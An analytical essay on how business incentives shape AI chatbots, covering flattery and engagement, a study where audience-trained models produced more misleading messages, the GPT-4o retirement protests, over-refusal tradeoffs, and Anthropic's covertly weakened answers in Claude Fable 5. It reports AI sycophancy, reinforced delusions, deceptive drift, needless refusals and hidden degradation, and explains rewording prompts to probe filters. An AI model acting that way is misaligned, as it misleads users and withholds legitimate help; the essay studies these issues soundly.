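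The realistic number probably depends on how much the chatbot flatters. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a narrow majority favoured a flattering chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked flattery beyond the ordinary level. If both results hold in real markets, competition would push companies towards the moderate flattery that customers enjoy, and a company that went as far as OpenAI did in April 2025 would lose customers.

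Whether a company gains from flattering users also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a candid company would hold 50% of the market each year. If it alone flatters, it gets 60% in the first year and, once people have suffered from its advice, 45% in every later year. Its cumulative lead over a candid policy is ten points after one year, five after two and zero after three, and it falls behind from the fourth. A company that can wait a decade should therefore stay candid, but one with a year-end target has a reason to flatter. OpenAI could not easily wait in December 2025. It had signed commitments of up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips and, according to the Journal article, might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept taking its customers.

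### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to honesty when models learn from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each subject, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by a version of GPT-4o, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience picked. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

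After training, each model competed against its original version on new subjects. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Wins against its original self | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
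| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, Llama's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material before training, but its pitch after training described the case as silicone, which the product description did not support.

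The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media for a 7.5% gain in engagement. Those figures are for Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% and whose win rate was 57.5%. For sales, the abstract pairs the gain from one training method with the rise in deception from the other, and for elections it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The matched figures in the table still support the main finding, but they show that most messages stayed accurate.

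The results also show that winning an audience doesn't require more deception. Llama became more popular on social media while its posts became more accurate. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them, so its extra falsehoods were a by-product of training and had almost no commercial value.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, saying in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that its version would make them more likely to buy. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. A real buyer who discovers that a watch case is plastic can return the watch and shop elsewhere. The experiment therefore resembles the first version of the Alder and Birch example, in which nobody finds out in time to punish the flatterer. Its results apply best to claims that audiences rarely check, such as a politician's account of an opponent, and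 less well to a chatbot whose users see whether their code runs.

### What subscriptions, advertising and contracts reward

How a company earns revenue affects how much it gains from each extra visit. A company that charges a flat subscription fee has little reason to prolong conversations, but it wants users to feel they would lose something by cancelling, either because the model is useful or because they have grown attached to it.

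With advertising, each additional conversation is another chance to show an ad. Advertisers also pay to reach people in particular states of mind. A firm that sells shop fittings would want to reach the man with the phone-case shop while he is still excited, not after he has heard a candid answer and dropped the idea. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI's system uses a language model to infer what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction for the ad space. The more a user reveals, the more precisely such a system can match him to an advertiser.

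Before ChatGPT began showing ads, OpenAI set limits on them in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). It promised that ads would be clearly labelled and separate from answers, and would not influence them. During the first test, it would not show ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to users it believed were under 18. The topic limits gave OpenAI less reason to prolong the most emotional conversations, since it couldn't sell ads beside them.

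OpenAI also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But time spent is a different measure from daily active users, so OpenAI could keep this promise while trying to get people to open ChatGPT every day, which was its goal in October 2025.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. This early evidence is reassuring but limited. The measures would probably catch an intrusive ad, but they might miss a gradual change in how the model answers, since people often fail to notice flattery.

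OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, and by the end of August its ad sales had reached an annualised $1 billion, as it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many as in late August, and showed ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that annualised advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak for online shopping. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure may not last. Even $3 billion is about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, so advertisers don't yet have much financial influence over the company.

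Advertising can also benefit users. It helps pay for a free service, and many of its users couldn't afford a subscription. Without ads, the company spends money on every answer to a free user and earns nothing from it, so it has a reason to choose the cheapest model, as it may have done when it removed the router. If an ad covers the cost of a slower and better answer, the company can afford to give one.

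In February 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would have no influence on its answers. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant might explore causes such as stress, habits or noise, but one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads shown separately from Claude's answers would encourage the company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. It also expected these incentives to grow once a company's revenue targets depended on ads.

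Refusing to show ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges and has far fewer free users. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its policy, and promised to explain its reasons if it did. Its claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is overstated, because a company that charges by the token earns more when a model writes at length or takes ten steps over a task that needs five. Business customers can limit this by comparing the cost of a finished job across suppliers, but a person chatting at home would rarely do so.

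### Whether reliability pays

Many people in the industry would reply that AI companies already lose customers when their models give bad advice. Businesses test models on their own work before they buy, and they lose money when a model invents a figure or praises broken code. In the invented example, a company that was the only one to flatter such customers would get well under half of them. By December 2025, Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients. Nolan attributes its popularity with businesses partly to its reputation for AI safety, but also to its popular coding tools. Nobody has measured how many of those clients would have left for a less careful company with equally good tools.

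Business customers don't always want reliability either, because some of them sell engagement. In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. A developer that sells to such an app takes on the app's incentive to keep users engaged.

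Reputation works less well with consumers because they often can't tell that an answer was bad. The mockery in April 2025 worked because the flattery was absurd and people could post it. When a chatbot is slightly too encouraging about thousands of business plans, no single answer is bad enough to share. When OpenAI released a less effusive model that August, it got little visible commercial reward. Two months later, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

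Businesses' demand for reliability protects consumers only to the extent that both get the same model. In December 2025, OpenAI's executives hoped that GPT-5.2 would win over programmers and companies. Altman planned to release another model in January, with better images, more speed and "a better personality", and then end the code red.

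## How protest brought GPT-4o back, and why it was later retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI explained in release notes, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), that existing conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers and businesses could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

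OpenAI sensibly wanted to simplify ChatGPT's confusing menu of models and move people to newer ones, since many had missed a year of improvements only because GPT-4o was the default. But the company seems not to have expected anyone to mourn the old model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some people had lost a way of working and others something more like a friend. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. The day after GPT-5's launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it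 back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. He also said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

Bringing GPT-4o back probably cost OpenAI little, since it was still running the model for its API customers. OpenAI also didn't restore it for free users.

### Why people complained instead of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people respond to a worsening product mainly by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. Customers who complain explain the problem, but a company can more easily ignore them if they have nowhere else to go.

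People tend to protest more when they would lose a lot by leaving. A novelist who had spent a year learning to get good dialogue out of GPT-4o would have lost much of that skill by moving to Claude or Gemini. Only OpenAI had the model she wanted, so complaining was her best chance of getting it back. Leaving made even less sense to people who saw the model as a companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user about a persona that, for that user, existed only in GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, argues that such people had no real way to leave, so they protested collectively.

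How a company makes a change also matters. According to reactance theory in psychology, people who feel that someone has taken a freedom from them try to win it back, and they resist open coercion most. Lai tested this on 1,482 posts about GPT-4o, using lists of phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice. Complaints about rights, consent or fair treatment appeared in 14.9% of posts with little or no mention of choice, 14.6% of the 41 posts that stated plainly that OpenAI had removed a choice, and 51.6% of the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such jump.

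Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice was a key catalyst of the protest, but the evidence is thin. The jump comes from 16 posts, and only about 5% of all posts described the loss of choice explicitly enough to be counted, although the phrase lists probably missed some. Someone who writes "forced" may also already be thinking about rights, so the word could be part of the complaint rather than its cause.

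Wu studied a much larger set of posts and found that only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This fits the idea that leaving was unattractive. But both researchers collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o, and a user who had quietly moved to Gemini had little reason to use that hashtag.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai studied English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described practical dependence on it, but most fitted none of Lai's categories. One user called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment.

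Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them. The model labelled 22,879 posts as containing an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
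|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Users also made demands in 27,560 of the posts. The most common, in 46% of these, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. In 42%, users wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. In about 13%, they objected to the way other people portrayed them, for example as addicted or deluded. They asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1%.

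These figures describe committed protesters, who wrote almost ten posts each on average. The sorting is also provisional. In an early check on 200 posts, a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority view of five language models about the reasons, but Wu hasn't yet run the same check on the demands.

Feelings also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. Japanese users more often wrote about losing a friend or trusted partner, while English speakers also protested, joked and posted memes. Naito attributes this to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but didn't measure how users saw themselves. Local habits on X could explain the difference just as well, as could the search terms,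 which may have found different kinds of users in each language. The gap is still large enough that a company reading only English complaints might underestimate how many of its users had grown attached.

### Whether newer models had lost empathy

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models showed less empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, with ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers sent these messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and an intermediate model, five times each, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

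| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The small difference in empathy could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising danger, and this could matter more than the averages suggest. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm disclosed acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, was better left to a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, against GPT-4o's 9.68.

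Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments. Its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have produced more striking insights as well as more failures. This is possible, but GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and the intermediate model, whose scores varied the most, did not win a comparable following.

The study doesn't show that the users were wrong. Subscribers were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, which are larger than GPT-5-mini. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. They defined empathy as recognising, reflecting and validating feelings, but someone may miss other things about a model, such as its jokes or the way it helped with a story. The scores came from a product made by the first author's company, and no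 human experts had checked them. The results on crises are more relevant to OpenAI's decisions, because they suggest that a model could seem just as caring and still miss that a user was in danger.

### Sending emotional conversations to other models

After August, paying users could select GPT-4o, but another model answered some of their messages. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, users noticed that replies to emotional messages no longer sounded like GPT-4o, and some accused OpenAI of passing off another model as GPT-4o.

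Turley said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switching was temporary and happened message by message. For example, if someone discussing a screenplay with GPT-4o mentioned that she had felt hopeless since her mother died, GPT-5 might answer that message, and GPT-4o could then answer her next question about the screenplay.

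If GPT-4o was as unreliable in a crisis as Keeman and Keeman's results suggest, this was a reasonable compromise. Users kept the model they liked for most purposes, and OpenAI used a more careful one where a mistake could be fatal. But many of these users valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations. Any detector also makes mistakes, and a sudden change of voice may upset a grieving person who is in no danger. In 21% of the posts in Wu's sample that contained a demand, users objected to routing and other interventions in the model's behaviour.

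OpenAI could have made the switching more obvious. In August, Altman had said that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. Turley said only that it would identify the active model "when asked", but users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask.

### What the 0.1% figure measured

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that GPT-5.2 now accounted for most usage, leaving "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". It didn't say which users it was counting, and the number of people still choosing GPT-4o depends heavily on that.

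*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that there were about 100,000 GPT-4o users, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users the previous autumn. If half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% of daily users would be 400,000 people. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of all weekly users, it would be 800,000.

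A daily count also misses people who use the model, but not on that day. If 100,000 people choose GPT-4o on an average day and each user averages 3.5 days a week, 200,000 different people use it in a week.

The larger problem is that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, yet apparently still counted in the total. The share among people who had the choice is:

share of those able to choose = share of all users ÷ fraction of users able to choose

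If, hypothetically, 5% of users could select GPT-4o, the 0.1% of all users who chose it would be 2% of those who had the option. The share of all users is a fair basis for deciding how much effort the company should put into the model, but it is a misleading measure of how many people would choose GPT-4o if they could.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a petition in which protesters also objected that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. Defaults strongly affect usage figures. When free users had to pick a reasoning model from the menu, hardly any of them did.

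Still, 2% of subscribers is a small minority. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, and its revenue was already in the billions. This probably helps explain why protest worked in August and failed in February. In August, OpenAI had just taken the default model away from everyone and didn't know how many people would leave. By January, it had five months of data on how many paying users still chose GPT-4o. Protesters posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and sent thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, but OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

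OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by publishing the share of subscribers who had used GPT-4o in the past month and how many of them renewed.

### OpenAI's case for retirement

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o mainly by saying that it had acted on users' feedback. It wrote that it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It then used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, improving their personality and support for creative work, letting users pick a base style such as "Friendly", and adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI considered GPT-4o's return a transition to these models, and argued that retiring it would free the company to improve the models most people used.

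This is a good argument for the people who mainly wanted a friendlier tone. A warmth setting also serves far more people than an old model kept behind a paywall. But the setting couldn't satisfy everyone, because OpenAI had changed more than the tone. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, GPT-4o's users also objected to new safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with it. OpenAI had presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, so it was knowingly refusing this demand.

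One OpenAI employee was blunter. In November 2025 he wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that he apologised for the wording but defended the reasoning. He thought GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to sycophancy, to mirroring users' emotions and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the protest as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to stop its retirement.

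The danger he described was real for some users. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens where ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. But protest is poor evidence of manipulation, because people would also fight to keep a model that had really helped them. People have also become attached to other discontinued models. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models in San Francisco a few days before GPT-5 came out.

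OpenAI's retirement notice didn't mention any danger from GPT-4o. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but the notice doesn't confirm this. If safety was the main reason, it is hard to see why OpenAI kept selling the model to subscribers for six months and left other versions in the API.

### The users' case for keeping it

Users argued on practical grounds that they had paid for a tool, built their work around it and lost it through no fault of their own. A new model can score higher on every test and still be worse for a particular job. GPT-4o's users had learned how to instruct it and what to expect from it, and they had to start that learning again with a new model.

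They also argued that companionship is a legitimate use. In *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition by and for neurodivergent users, a medical copywriter wrote that the model had helped her stop catastrophising and that her clinical psychologist had "noticed marked improvement". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people, for example by letting them practise social skills. She also warned that some would grieve its loss much as they would grieve for a friend. Personal accounts like the copywriter's can't show what GPT-4o did for the average user, but they are evidence that some people got more from it than flattery.

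The argument about choice doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone. One user in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. That goes too far as a general claim, because no company can run every old model forever. A convincing narrower version is that adults who know a model's faults and pay for it should be able to weigh those faults themselves, unless the harm is serious or falls on somebody else.

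By January, the remaining GPT-4o users were better able to judge which model they preferred than they had been in August. People who protested in the first 48 hours had barely tried GPT-5. Those who still chose GPT-4o five months later had been able to compare it with several newer models, and had gone out of their way to choose it. Their choice was closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers is. But habit or dependence could also have kept them using it, and a trial by Kirk and colleagues found that people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less.

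The posts are good evidence that OpenAI harmed some customers by removing GPT-4o without notice. Customers reported lost work, companionship and choice, and Altman conceded the harm. The posts are much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o was good for its users, because someone it had helped through a depression and someone it had encouraged in a delusion might have written the same post.

The users had the stronger argument about notice. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice of GPT-4o's retirement but gave them 15 days. The table compares this with the notice it gave API customers, using dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and a later version of it.

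| Access to GPT-4o | Announced | Ended or due to end | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, version used in ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| API, original version of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| API, last two versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

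Businesses thus had three months to replace a model almost identical to the one subscribers lost with two weeks' notice. OpenAI could reply that subscribers had known since August that GPT-4o's return might be temporary, but it gave them no retirement date until the end of January. A longer overlap would also have cost little if so few people were using the model.

### GPT-4o since its retirement from ChatGPT

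On 28 February 2026, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Others tried to rebuild the model through the API, but they could only partly succeed because OpenAI removed the version that ChatGPT had used from the API four days after it removed the model from ChatGPT. The remaining versions dated from 2024, and OpenAI has never offered a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT had used.

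The protesters' demands have since become more modest. According to 量子位, they first wanted GPT-4o restored, then an end to secret substitutions, and then the publication of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computing power could use them to run the model. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version. It noted that OpenAI's own 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously. The coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights if it wouldn't publish them yet.

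Publishing the weights would address OpenAI's objection that it can't maintain old models indefinitely. But the low ratings don't cover GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users, which is the risk its critics worry about. The March 2025 version is apparently GG, the sycophantic version that OpenAI restored in the April rollback. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could no longer send a suicidal user's message to a safer model or withdraw the model if new harms emerged.

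The main petition to keep GPT-4o, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. A separate petition to release the model's weights for non-commercial research had 472. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the later demands.

Three days later OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave GPT-5's API customers six months but GPT-4o's only three, and didn't explain the difference in the announcement. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

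## What happens when users complain of needless refusals

GPT-4o's users protested because OpenAI had taken away a model they liked. Customers also complain when a model refuses their requests. Some of these refusals are needless, because the request is harmless and only resembles a harmful one. In late 2023, users ridiculed Claude 2.1 for refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily.

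In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It also found that the model had become more cautious than intended and was refusing some ordinary requests.

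A model should clearly answer the question about Python. Many other refusals are harder to judge, because a model that answers more of the harmless requests of a certain kind will also answer more of the dangerous ones.

### Two kinds of mistake

Developers often check requests with a classifier, a smaller AI system that estimates how likely a request is to be dangerous. The developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The table compares two invented filters.

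| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one caught | about 105 | about 12 |

Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even with a small error rate, more than 99% of the requests that the strict filter blocks are harmless. A user who complains about a block is therefore almost certainly right that his request was harmless, even when the filter is working as the developer intends.

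The last row understates the price of strictness. A developer who switches from the looser filter to the strict one catches 15 more dangerous requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, which is 600 for each. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much harm a dangerous request can do. To keep total harm as low as possible, a developer should block a request when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

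where p is the probability that the request is dangerous, H is the harm from answering a dangerous request, and C is the cost of blocking a harmless one. If H is 10,000 times C, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. That would be far too strict for questions about picking locks, but the ratio could be much higher for a question that might help someone spread a disease. Nobody knows H at all precisely, so two careful companies could set the same filter at quite different levels.

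Developers can lower C by passing a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which lets them justify a stricter filter. They can also train a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, which reduces wrong blocks without letting more dangerous requests through. Complaints help most with this, since they show which harmless requests the classifier wrongly blocks.

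### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. It also gave Mythos 5, the same model with some restrictions lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

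The announcement left out a further restriction, on "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models), which Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage at length. The passage's examples of such work were the software for a model's first training on bulk text, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector, or giving a small part of the model a little extra training.

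Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet within hours of the launch, the limits had provoked far more anger than the classifiers that interrupted up to one session in twenty. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included open-source researchers who don't usually side with Anthropic and AI safety experts who do.

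In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), a small developer, describes training his own software to rank search results for a travel app. He wasn't building a frontier model, but ordinary companies now use many techniques that only AI labs used a few years ago, and Anthropic hadn't clearly said which work it restricted. If Fable 5 gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had affected the answer.

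Hidden weakening can thus harm a user more than a refusal. A programmer who gets a refusal can turn to another model or a colleague within a minute, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a week trying to make it work. Users whom the limits never affect also become suspicious, because any disappointing answer about AI might be a weakened one. Anthropic had already lost some goodwill. According to Goldman, developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had made it worse.

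Anthropic gave way within two days. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. On 11 June the company replaced the passage in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Under the revised version, a flagged request in Claude's own apps goes to Opus 4.8, and the user learns which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests from businesses by default and gives a reason, but businesses can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

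The limits stayed in place. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals.

### Why visible limits need to be broader

Anthropic had another reason for the secrecy besides avoiding an argument. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, while catching very few harmless requests.

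Suppose an engineer at a rival lab asks how to coordinate a training run across 10,000 chips. If he sees a notice, he can reword the question as one about simulating the weather and keep rewording it until the notice stops appearing, learning a little more each time about where the boundary lies. To stop him, the filter must also catch the reworded versions, including some that real weather scientists would send. With a hidden limit, he gets an answer every time and doesn't know which answers Anthropic has weakened, so a narrow filter may be enough.

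Giving up this advantage had a drawback. The spokesperson warned that the new safeguards might wrongly block more requests while Anthropic refined them. The researchers who demanded visibility were in effect asking for a broader limit, although many would have preferred no limit.

But secrecy also removes a check on the filter. Users who don't know that a limit has affected them can't report the mistake, so outsiders had no way to test the claim of very few wrong blocks, and Anthropic would have lost its easiest source of corrections. Secrecy might not have fooled the intended targets for long either. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the limits existed, and a well-funded rival lab could run the same task on Fable 5 and on a competing model and compare the results. A developer like Ready could rarely afford to run that test, so secrecy would probably have been most effective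 at misleading people Anthropic had no wish to stop.

### Whether the limits protected Anthropic's business

The other charge was that Anthropic had passed off a commercial restriction as a safety measure. The company had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week earlier. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, took the policy as Anthropic telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

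Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers more quickly build systems as risky as Anthropic's, without comparable safeguards. It had raised this concern in a February risk report, four months before the launch, and admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Anthropic also argued in the card that classifiers would stop the developers most willing to ignore its terms of service, which already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

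A company worried about safety and a company protecting its lead would both have imposed this limit, so the limit alone isn't evidence of either motive. The revenue at stake isn't evidence either, because 0.03% of traffic is too little to count as a sacrifice. The exemptions are more informative. At launch, Anthropic planned trusted-access programmes that would lift the cybersecurity and biology restrictions for vetted users, but its announcement described none for AI developers with good safeguards. If the danger comes from developers who lack safeguards, one would expect Anthropic to exempt those who have them. But a rival's safeguards are harder to vet than a hospital laboratory, and few rivals would let Anthropic inspect theirs.

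In Interconnects, Lambert drew a similar inference from the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they frustrated people. But he asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of filter, and took the difference as a sign that the company was entrenching its position. Anthropic removed that difference two days later. It has not answered Howard's objection, which applies equally to visible limits.

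Companies may refuse to help their competitors, and most people would find that unremarkable. Anthropic invited more suspicion by citing only safety as the reason for a rule that also suited its business.

### A government complaint and a stricter filter

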